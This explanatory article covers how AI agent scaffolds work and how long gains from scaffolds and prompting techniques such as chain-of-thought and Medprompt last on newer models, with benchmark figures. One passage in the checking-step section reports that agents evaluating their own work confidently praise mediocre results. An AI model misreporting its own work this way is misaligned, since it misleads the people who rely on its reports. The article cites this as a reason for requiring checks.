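# How long gains from AI scaffolding and prompt engineering last when new models arrive

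## Models, scaffolds and prompting techniques

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its developer can improve it by training it further, which changes the numbers (the weights) inside the network. Prompting techniques and scaffolds can improve its results without changing the weights. A prompting technique is a reusable way of wording or structuring a request, such as asking for the reasoning before the answer. A scaffold is the software that feeds the model its input and acts on its output. Developers and researchers have put a great deal of work into both since 2022, while new and stronger models have kept arriving, and it is not obvious how much of that work remains useful with each new model.

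### What a model does on its own

The underlying model is the trained network itself, without the software around it. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), about OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin explains what happens in a single call to a model. A program translates the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that each point to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces more tokens, and the program turns them back into text. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can use in one call, counting both input and output.

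After that, the model stops. It has no memory between calls and no loop to restart it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) begins its glossary with this point. A conversation seems continuous to the user because software sends the whole history back to the model with each new message. The model also can't take actions itself. It can write a command as text, but another program has to run it.

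### One small task, step by step

Claude Code is a coding agent that the AI company Anthropic builds around its Claude models. In its documentation, *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a user who types the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is one file in a larger software project.

Before calling the model, the scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any earlier conversation and the user's message. The model's first output is a structured request to run the project's tests. The scaffold runs them, adds the result (three failures) to the prompt and calls the model again. The second output requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file, which the scaffold supplies. The third requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run, and this time the three tests that failed pass. The fourth output contains no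 tool request, only a sentence reporting that the bug is fixed. The scaffold treats the absence of a tool request as the signal to stop and returns the sentence to the user.

Between the first call and the fourth, the scaffold changed only the prompt, and the model's weights stayed the same. People in this field call this kind of system an agent, meaning a model in a loop with tools, whose next step depends on the result of the last one.

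### The parts of a scaffold

The scaffold sends the standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, before the user's request on every call. These instructions can be specific to one model. According to Bolin, Codex ships with separate instruction files for different models, including one for GPT-5.2-Codex, so switching models also changes the system prompt.

*Tools* are the actions the model can request. The model receives each tool as a name, a description and a list of parameters. For instance, the shell tool in Codex takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The auth.ts task needed three tools, one to run commands, one to read files and one to edit them.

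The *control loop* calls the model, runs the tools and determines when to stop. It may also limit the number of steps or spending, though Claude Code sets neither limit by default. A limit of two tool-using turns would have ended the auth.ts task just before the edit, so a simple scaffold setting can determine whether a capable model succeeds.

*Context management* means deciding what the prompt contains as it grows. One large file can add thousands of tokens, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single request, enough to exhaust the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the older part of the history with a summary as the history approaches the limit. Users of early versions of Codex had to trigger compaction manually, but the current version does it automatically once the token count passes a threshold.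 Compaction loses information, which may include instructions from the start of a long session. A more drastic alternative is to clear the context and start again from a handoff note. Anthropic has used such resets in long-running agents, but they add complexity and depend on the note containing everything the next session needs.

*Memory* stores information that should outlast the context window. Hugging Face distinguishes short-term memory, which is the current contents of the window, from long-term memory, which the scaffold stores elsewhere and puts back into the prompt when relevant. In Claude Code, the simplest form is a text file named CLAUDE.md, where users write lasting rules about a project. The scaffold inserts the file into every request, so the rules survive compaction even if the user's opening message does not. Some scaffolds also give the model a folder for its own notes.

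The *checking step* in the example was the second run of the tests. A scaffold can let the model decide whether to run this check or require it, for example through a hook. A hook is ordinary code that runs at a fixed point, such as when the agent finishes. One reason to require the check is that agents evaluating their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a human observer finds it mediocre, as Anthropic reports from its own testing.

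*Permissions* determine which tool calls run immediately, which need a person's approval and which the scaffold blocks. When Claude Code refuses a call, it returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result, and the model usually tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. Codex adds a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network, but it covers only Codex's built-in shell tool. Unlike the other parts of a scaffold, which mainly help the agent finish its task, permissions mainly limit what it can do.

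Agents vary widely in how much of each part they need. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven scaffolds, nearly all of them for coding. The smallest is mini-SWE-agent, a research tool of roughly 100 lines. It is a minimal scaffold, the simplest loop that lets a model act, and so a natural baseline for measuring larger ones.

| Part | mini-SWE-agent | An elaborate form among the eleven |
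|---|---|---|
| Control loop | One plain loop | OpenHands: a permanent log of events, with actions in parallel batches |
| Tools | A command shell | Claude Code: 43 separate tools |
| Context and memory | The full history, never shortened | Codex: notes that the agent maintains across sessions |
| Permissions | Limits on cost and steps | Codex: policy rules, a model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox |

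### "Scaffold" and "harness"

Many sources from 2026 say "harness" where older ones say "scaffold". Anthropic's glossary has the neatest version of the newer usage: ["Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it,"](#) 

a definition that Anthropic wrote with its own product in mind. In what follows, "scaffold" covers both words. Barbaste and colleagues treat them as near-synonyms, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines "agent harness (or scaffold)" as a single thing.

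Sources define "scaffolding" and "harness" differently. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (its instructions, tool descriptions and output format) and "harness" for the code that calls the model and handles its requests, though it acknowledges that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for all of these. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes a stricter definition that requires four elements at runtime: a loop, tools that can alter an environment, context management, and some control that works whether or not the model complies. Context management counts only if the content of the task, and not just the length of the history, determines what stays in the context. mini-SWE-agent only lets its history accumulate, so it seems to fall outside this definition, although Barbaste and colleagues count it among their eleven. An *evaluation harness*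 is separate software that runs an agent through a set of test tasks and records the scores.

### ReAct, benchmarks and ablations

The loop in the auth.ts example descends from ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). At step *t* an agent has a context *c*ₜ, the record of everything it has observed and done so far, and it chooses an action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An item from *L* is called a "thought". A thought doesn't affect the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought), and later choices can draw on it. The researchers put a few worked examples of thoughts, actions and observations in the prompt and had Google's PaLM-540B model continue the pattern on a new problem.

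Testing whether this helps requires a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Yao and colleagues used several, including ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores in a simulated home. Work on coding agents often uses SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problem reports from Python projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Outputs vary from run to run, so careful evaluators run each task several times. Anthropic stresses that a score on an agent benchmark measures the model and scaffold together.

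Separating the two contributions requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one part and holds the rest fixed. Yao and colleagues removed only the thoughts from their worked examples. On ALFWorld, the best of six prompts solved 71% of games with thoughts, and the best without them solved 45%. The benefit was much smaller on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, where 27.4% of answers were correct with thoughts and 25.7% without. Reasoning alone, with no searching, did slightly better, at 29.4%. The results also depended on the underlying model. With two smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods on the same questions.

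An ablation can show that a part matters without showing why. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed ReAct's performance on ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the problem at hand, not to the alternation of thoughts and actions or the content of the thoughts. Even substituting synonyms in the examples disrupted the results. This explanation is hard to reconcile fully with the original ablation, which used the same examples with and without thoughts. The disagreement affects how long the gain should last. If thoughts supply reasoning that the model would otherwise omit, a model that reasons unprompted may no longer need them. If the benefit comes from near-copies of the answer, it may have little to do with reasoning in any model.

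Benchmark results also show that a very small scaffold can be enough for an agent to complete SWE-bench Verified tasks. Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent's reported results on that benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. These results come from different models and dates, so they do not isolate the scaffold's contribution. Much of the extra code in the larger systems handles safety, error recovery, cost and extensions.

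### From step-by-step prompts to harness engineering

Attention has moved from the prompt to the software around it, and partly back to the model. In 2022 researchers found that prompting a model to reason step by step improved its answers to some kinds of problem. In 2023 developers took up agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, such as LangChain and AutoGen. From late 2024 companies released reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, that were trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a similar history into four phases: prompts, then workflows and context, then harnesses, and finally the training of agent behaviour into the model. It adds that all four still coexist.

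The term "harness engineering" dates from February 2026, when the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto used it in *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026) for the habit of responding to each mistake an agent makes by building something to prevent it from recurring. This could be a new line in the agent's instruction file or a new tool, such as a script that takes screenshots so that the agent can inspect its own work. Six days later OpenAI published Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), about a team that had spent five months building a software product without writing any of its code by hand. Codex wrote about a million lines. The engineers focused on documentation that the agent could navigate, automatic checks on the structure of the code, and access to logs and a browser.

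Developers write scaffolds and prompts in response to how particular models behave. Each line in the instruction file for Ghostty, Hashimoto's terminal program, addresses a bad behaviour by an agent running on the models available at the time. Lopopolo admits not knowing how the team's system will evolve as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as the model improves.

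## What a scaffold gain is and how it can end

A first check on whether a scaffold has gone out of date needs only four benchmark scores, from the old and new models each run with and without the scaffold. In practice, the runs "without" it use something simpler, usually a minimal scaffold, and the result depends a good deal on what the evaluator picks.

### Gain, retention and lead time

Write *s* for the scaffold, *m* for the model and *b* for the baseline. The *scaffold gain* is the difference between two scores on the same tasks:

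*G*(*s*, *m*) = score(*m*, *s*) − score(*m*, *b*)

*Retention* is the share of the gain that carries over to a new model:

*R* = *G*(*s*, new) / *G*(*s*, old)

A retention of 1 means the scaffold helps the new model as much as it helped the old one, 0 means it no longer helps, and a negative value means it does harm. Retention can exceed 1 if the new model makes better use of the scaffold.

*Lead time* is how long newer models with the baseline take to match the older model with the scaffold. If baseline scores rise by *r* points a month, then roughly

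*L* = *G*(*s*, old) / *r*

Guo and colleagues collected SWE-bench Verified results that provide a small worked example. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. The older model solved 52.8% of the tasks with the baseline scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. It solved 63.2% with a fuller scaffold, SWE-agent plus editing tools, a gain of 10.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 64.9% and 72.4% with the same two scaffolds, a gain of 7.5 points, so retention was 0.72. The baseline score rose by 12.1 points in three months, or about 4 a month, so the older model's 10.4-point gain gave a lead time of 2.6 months. The scores are consistent with this estimate, since by May the new model with mini-SWE-agent (64.9%) had already passed the old model with the fuller scaffold (63.2%).

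So the scaffold lost its whole lead within three months but kept most of its gain. Someone who says a new model "made the scaffold obsolete" may mean that it lost its lead or that it lost its gain, but only low retention of the gain is a reason to delete the code.

The 0.72 is less solid than it looks. With 500 tasks in the benchmark, sampling error gives each score a standard error of about two points and each gain one of about three, so the drop from 10.4 to 7.5 could easily be chance. (This treats the runs as independent. Both scaffolds faced the same tasks, so the true error is probably somewhat smaller.)

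### The choice of baseline

All three quantities change with the baseline. Guo and colleagues also list the scores Anthropic reported for the same two models in its own scaffold, 63.7% and 72.7%. The table compares Anthropic's scaffold with each of the other two.

| Vendor scaffold compared with | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent plus tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.9 points | 0.5 points |
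| Gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Retention | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Monthly rise of the baseline | 4.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Lead time | 2.7 months | 5 days |

Both columns are valid. The left one is for a forecaster who wants to know how much good software can improve a model, and the right one is for a developer who already has SWE-agent and is deciding whether to build something more elaborate. The retention figure in the right column is close to meaningless, though, because half a point is only two or three tasks. Even the sign of that half point is in doubt. According to the *SWE-bench Verified* page from the research group Epoch AI, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaluation used only 489 of the 500 tasks. Counting the missing eleven as failures would lower the vendor score to about 62.3%, below SWE-agent plus tools.

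Weak baselines have the opposite effect and make a scaffold's gain look larger. On WebArena, a benchmark of errands on simulated websites, Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o scores 13.1% with no agent scaffold, 19.2% with the weakest named scaffold and 54.6% with the best. The best scaffold's gain is therefore 41.5 points over the model alone and 35.4 over the weakest scaffold. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) includes an even lower baseline. Its figures for the two entries using only GPT-4 work out to 22.4% and 2.8%, and nearly any later scaffold would show a large gain over the 2.8%.

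The obvious remedy is to keep one baseline fixed. SWE-bench roughly does this by running every model in mini-SWE-agent, and its maintainers say they do not tune the setup for higher scores. But the baseline has still changed. Version 1 read the model's commands from its ordinary text, while version 2 uses the structured tool requests that newer models produce, and the maintainers warn that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

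### Five endings

A falling gain has several possible causes, which call for different responses from whoever maintains the scaffold.

*Absorption* occurs when the new model does unaided what the scaffold made the old one do. The compulsory bug-fixing workflow in *PatchPilot* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a good candidate. It writes a test that reproduces the bug, locates the faulty lines, generates patches, validates them, and refines the best one until it passes or the limit on patches is reached. In a run that Anthropic had published a few months earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only two tools and a prompt that suggested an approach, and it wrote its own script to reproduce a bug, edited the code and ran the script again. If a model does this reliably, forcing it to do so adds nothing. To test for absorption, one can remove the stage, run the new model and read the transcripts. If the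 stage has been absorbed, the score will hold and the transcripts will show the model carrying out the step anyway. An unchanged score alone might only mean that the step never mattered.

In a *reversal*, the scaffold restricts or misleads the new model, and removing it raises the score. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, which introduces an open-source scaffold called Simple Strands Agent, reports that improvements made for one model "often degrade, disappear, or even regress with newer models". It gives no figures for that claim, but describes how the same instruction can help one model and hurt another. Telling Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls stopped them from reasoning too long before checking anything, but Gemini and Grok models took the number literally and made empty calls to reach it.

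A negative gain is not enough to establish a reversal. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop, and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. Both vendor scaffolds therefore have a negative gain, but they were also much cheaper and faster. Claude Code cost $0.67 and took just over two minutes per task, compared with $1.92 and more than nine minutes for mini-SWE-agent. The vendor scaffolds may have scored lower because they stopped earlier. To establish a reversal, an evaluator would have to give both scaffolds the same budget and show that the same vendor scaffold had helped an earlier model.

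A *benchmark ceiling* hides a gain that still exists. By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, and Vals AI stopped running the benchmark on new models. A scaffold could then add at most 3 points, so one that had added 10.4 points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could show a retention of at most 0.29, however useful it remained on harder work. Repeating the comparison on harder tasks would show whether the gain comes back. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had reached 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified in the minimal loop, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Guo and colleagues found scores from 58.0% to 76.4% across scaffolds. Those are public submissions with differing settings, so the 18.4-point range is only suggestive evidence of a scaffold gain.

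A scaffold can also keep its full gain and fall out of use through *replacement*, because a better one exists. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly. The models had not changed, and the old setup worked as well as it ever had. To detect a replacement, one runs the baseline, the old scaffold and its rival on the same new model. The old scaffold should still beat the baseline and lose to the rival. (Epoch AI changed three things at once, so its upgrade does not show how much the scaffold contributed.)

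In *withdrawal*, a gain ends because the software stops working or the model's developer removes an interface the scaffold relied on, regardless of what the model can do. A minor example is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent set it to zero, but only for models that accepted the setting. A scaffold whose gain came from zero temperature would have lost that gain on the other models, however capable they were. To check for withdrawal, a researcher can restore the missing piece by running the old version of the software or writing an adapter for the new interface. If the gain returns, it had ended only because the scaffold lost access to that piece.

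### Scaffold spreads on SWE-bench Verified

Results on SWE-bench Verified, now a historical benchmark, seem at first to show that scaffolds matter much less with newer models. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% with SWE-agent and 53.6% with PatchPilot, a spread of 20.0 points. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% in publicly available scaffolds, a spread of 4.4 points.

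Part of the narrowing could be a ceiling effect, since each further point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. Log-odds roughly correct for this. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so a rise from 90% to 95% equals one from 50% to about 68%. In log-odds, the spread is 0.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 for the Opus models. The later spread is 22% of the earlier one in points and 29% in log-odds, so a ceiling at 100% explains very little of the narrowing.

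The real ceiling may have been below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name not given in the problem. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If these were unsolvable, the ceiling was near 83.6%. In that case, replacing 1 with 0.836 in the formula gives spreads of 0.98 and 0.61. The later spread would then be 62% of the earlier one, and the ceiling would account for a large part of the narrowing.

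The truth lies somewhere between these cases, but it is hard to say where. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of only 5–10%. Models could also solve some of the faulty problems because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling the release notes of the software it was repairing. Later models scored far above 83.6%.

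A simpler explanation for the narrowing is that the survey appears to mix two models. Anthropic released both under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and an upgrade in October. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the upgrade raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 33.4% to 49.0%. The survey's 33.6% entry has the date of the June model, while its other Claude 3.5 Sonnet entries come from the October model wherever they specify a version. Without the June entry, the narrowing disappears. The remaining Claude 3.5 Sonnet entries range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points (0.18 in log-odds), compared with 4.4 points (0.24) for the Opus models.

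The Opus figures have a similar flaw, because they pool two models. The 73.2% is from Opus 4, which scored 5.6 points lower in mini-SWE-agent, at 67.6%. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in the much larger OpenHands, and did clearly better only in Anthropic's own scaffold, at 80.9%. The spread for Opus 4.5 is 4.1 points if Anthropic's scaffold is included and 0.8 if it isn't.

The models were also tested with different sets of scaffolds. The survey has no results for PatchPilot on an Opus model or for mini-SWE-agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also omits the strongest system built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AgentScope, which Martinez and Franch list at 63.4%. AgentScope had the model attempt each task several times and used a second, specially trained model to choose among the attempts. Including it would widen the spread for the October model from 4.6 points to 14.4, though some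 of that gain comes from the second model. Because the spread depends so much on which systems are included, these results cannot show whether scaffold gains shrank. Showing that would require running the same scaffolds on every model.

### Lead time over nine months

The same benchmark, SWE-bench, gives firmer evidence about lead time because it tested many models in nearly the same minimal loop, mini-SWE-agent. Scores rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. That is 24 points in nine months, or about 2.7 a month. At that rate, better models would match a 20-point scaffold gain in about seven and a half months and a 10-point gain in a little under four.

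The estimate depends on which models are compared. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the baseline rose by 4 points a month, and at that rate a 20-point lead would last five months. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the newer Opus 4.6 at 75.6%, slightly below its predecessor. Measuring from February 2025 to that model's release a year later gives 1.9 points a month and a lead of ten and a half months. Reasoning settings also matter, since Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% at a medium setting, and the change from version 1 of mini-SWE-agent to version 2 may have affected the comparison. The data support only a rough estimate of five to ten months.

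Contamination probably makes these lead times look shorter than they were. If scores rose partly because models had memorized solutions, real ability grew more slowly than the scores, and a good scaffold stayed ahead for longer on code that no model had seen. Lead time also shortens whenever model progress speeds up, even if the scaffold helps each new model as much as it helped the last.

### Compute-equivalent gain

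Ten points on SWE-bench Verified and ten points on WebArena are different amounts of improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts such gains in a common unit by estimating how much more training computation would produce the same result. If a model trained with an amount of computation *C* performs as well with the improvement as a model trained with *C*′ would without it, the *compute-equivalent gain* is *C*′/*C*.

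One of their examples is LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, tests code as it goes and returns to the more promising branches. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 10. Most of the techniques they surveyed, which also included prompting and extra training, had gains above 5.

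The individual numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments, and those results often yield only a lower bound. For LATS on the question set HotpotQA, they estimated a gain of about 400 by assuming that performance rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation. They based the line on two data points and call the estimate very uncertain.

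The unit also leaves out much of what a scaffold's user would want to know. A gain of 10 on programming problems does not make GPT-3.5 as good as GPT-4 at anything else, whereas extra training tends to improve a model at all kinds of tasks. Running costs appear in a separate column, and the cost of the programmers' work does not appear at all. LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem, which the user pays for every time, while a developer pays for training once.

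A compute-equivalent gain also does not convert directly into lead time. If training computation grew fourfold each year, a figure chosen for illustration, a gain of 10 would equal about 20 months of growth. But new models benefit from better training methods and data too, so the actual lead would be shorter. The estimates do not measure retention, because Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the model size used in the original paper. They note that step-by-step prompting typically helped larger models more, and they leave open how the gains change as training computation grows.

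## Prompting techniques before and after reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, produced some of the largest gains from wording alone. It is also the clearest candidate for absorption, because developers have since trained models to reason without being asked. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. On eight models running without a reasoning mode, a step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 52.7%. On four open-weight models that reason on their own, accuracy went from 70.8% to 70.7%. These results are consistent with absorption, but they do not quite measure retention, because the two groups contain different models rather than older and newer versions of the same ones.

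### How chain-of-thought prompting worked

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. If it has to answer a word problem immediately, it must get the number right within a few tokens. Writing down intermediate results first lets it build on them.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues put eight worked solutions in the prompt before the question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM 540B scored 56.9% with these examples and 17.9% with examples that gave only the answers. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step." Adding it raised the GSM8K score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7%.

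*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) suggests that a phrase like "Let's think step by step", which is too short to teach a model arithmetic, works as a cue for reasoning the model has already learned. In the small open model Olmo-3-7B, the most effective opening phrases shifted the model's internal states towards those associated with worked reasoning in its training data. The researchers then edited the training data to give a nonsense phrase the same effect. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 6% to 17% with "Think duck duck goose", slightly above the 15% that "Think step by step" reached after the same edit. If the phrase only triggers something the model has already learned, a developer can remove the need for it by making that behaviour the default.

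Developers did this partly by tuning models on data full of step-by-step solutions, as *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes. From 2024 they also used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the results, and training makes the reasoning behind high-scoring results more likely. OpenAI trained o1 this way and, according to *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), advised users not to ask it for step-by-step reasoning.

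### The gain on later models

Later researchers have repeated the comparison on GSM8K. Pushkin and colleagues added Kojima's sentence to the bare question for three small models, and *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) used a similar sentence with OpenAI's models.

| Model | Without | With | Gain in points | Errors removed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | 39.0 | 48% | Wei and colleagues |
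| text-davinci-002 | 10.4% | 40.7% | 30.3 | 34% | Kojima and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 | 43% | Pushkin and colleagues |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 | 14% | Pushkin and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 | 20% | Pushkin and colleagues |
| GPT-4o (100 problems) | 88.0% | 93.0% | 5.0 | 42% | Khan |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 2.4 | 39% | Khan |

The gain in points has nearly vanished. Much of that is a ceiling effect, since GPT-5 had only six points left to gain, and the prompt still removed 39% of its errors. For Qwen2.5 and Mathstral, which its developer tuned for mathematics, the loss appears both in points and as a share of errors. The GPT-5 result may overstate the prompt's benefit. Khan's wording also asked the model to state its final answer clearly, and the scoring program used the last number in the response when it found no marked answer,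 so some of the 31 extra problems may only have been easier to score.

The baseline in the "without" column also changes partway down the table. Wei's baseline gave PaLM examples with bare answers, which discourage reasoning. The later baselines posed the question and let the model respond in any form.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters. They tested 29 open-weight models, six larger ones and Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship, with any reasoning mode switched off. Each model gave two kinds of direct answer. For the requested answer, the prompt asked for only the result. For the forced answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut it off after 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

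On 398 MATH-500 problems, chain-of-thought prompting gave Qwen4-Max 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 over its forced ones. The gains differ because the model often reasoned even when the prompt told it to show no working, and 79% of its requested answers ran past 16 tokens. A second model judged 80 of Qwen4-Max's long answers from across the study and found a reasoning step in every one. This is close to the transcript test for absorption but stricter, because the researchers told the model to show no working instead of only removing the instruction to reason. Among the 29 smaller models, 43% of requested GSM8K answers were long, as were nearly all answers when the prompt gave no instruction about working.

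Written reasoning is still as useful as it was, but most of the benefit of asking models for it has disappeared. On MATH-500, more accurate models gained more from reasoning when compared with forced answers, by about one extra point for each point of baseline accuracy, but the gain barely varied with baseline accuracy when compared with requested answers.

The Wharton School's Generative AI Labs had already reported the decline in 2025, in its second *Prompting Science* report. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the report as finding that explicit chain-of-thought prompts bring reasoning models minimal benefit. Ariel and colleagues add that such findings rest on requested baselines, which hide the value of the reasoning itself. The same caveat applies to the 4.4 points that Preet and colleagues found on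 models without a reasoning mode.

None of these tests used a step-by-step prompt on a current flagship model with reasoning on. Preet and colleagues ran the commercial reasoning models with direct prompts only. They found that switching reasoning on raised accuracy by 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off in their flagship models, so the old baseline without reasoning is largely unavailable for those models.

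### The prompting inversion

Khan also tested a stricter prompt, called Sculpting, which told the model to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, without outside common sense. On GPT-4o, Sculpting scored 97%, compared with 93% for the plain step-by-step prompt. On GPT-5, it scored 94.0%, compared with 96.4% for the plain prompt. Khan calls this reversal a prompting inversion.

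The proposed explanation is that Sculpting's rules kept GPT-4o from reading too much into a problem but made GPT-5 take problems too literally. In one problem, Christina buys 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice, but with Sculpting it used the stated ratio. Another problem describes one phone as "two times older" than a second. GPT-5 normally took this to mean twice the age, but with Sculpting it took it to mean three times the age and got the wrong answer.

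The evidence for the reversal is stronger on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o. Khan ran GPT-4o once on 100 problems, so the four-point lead is four problems and could easily be chance. The GPT-5 result comes from 1,317 problems, and the 31-problem gap is too large to dismiss. It is less certain which model produced that result, because Khan's identifier for GPT-5 has a date in October 2024, while the version that Preet and colleagues used is from August 2025. Compared with the bare question, Sculpting added nine points on GPT-4o and nothing on GPT-5, where both scored 94.0%. Sculpting therefore lost its advantage over the bare question but did no harm, and the reversal appears only when it is compared with the other prompt.

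Other model families don't follow one pattern. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested five prompting methods on three pairs of models, using 195 programming tasks. Adding two examples raised the number of tasks solved by 10.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 2.8% on GPT-4o, so about 27% of the gain remained. The examples lowered the number by 5.5% on Qwen2 but raised it by 2.4% on its successor, Qwen2.5. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped Mistral-7B by 10.0% and hurt Mistral Large by 3.8%, though those two differ in size far more than a model and its successor normally do. These percentages amount to a few tasks each, and all six models predate reasoning models. Still, the Qwen result suggests that a newer model can benefit from a prompt that hurt its predecessor.

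### Medprompt, part by part

Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers published in 2023, is a prompting method for medical exam questions. For each question, it added similar solved questions to the prompt, with explanations that GPT-4 had written, and had the model reason step by step. It then ran the question several times with the answer options shuffled and took a majority vote. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 78.9% with no examples, and GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 90.2%.

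In September 2024, o1-preview scored 96.0% when given only the questions. GPT-4 Turbo had come out in November 2023, so Medprompt's lead lasted about ten months. GPT-4o had reached only 84.4% unaided, so a single release ended the lead. Memorization probably doesn't explain o1-preview's score, because it also beat GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, 98.2% to 92.7%, on the Japanese licensing exam of February 2024, held after o1's training data ended.

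Nori and colleagues then tested the components separately on o1-preview. Five worked examples lowered its MedQA score, a more detailed task description helped slightly, and majority voting helped on every benchmark. Medprompt as a whole lost its lead, but majority voting, one of its parts, still helped, probably because several independent attempts give the system something that even one well-reasoned attempt does not.

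### What each technique supplies

The Medprompt results suggest sorting techniques by what they give the model, and asking whether a stronger model could provide it unaided.

A model can provide its own reasoning procedure. Preet and colleagues tested five prompts that asked for reasoning, some with elaborate plans. On models without a reasoning mode, each prompt added between 3.9 and 4.7 points, with no significant differences among the five. None helped the models that already reasoned.

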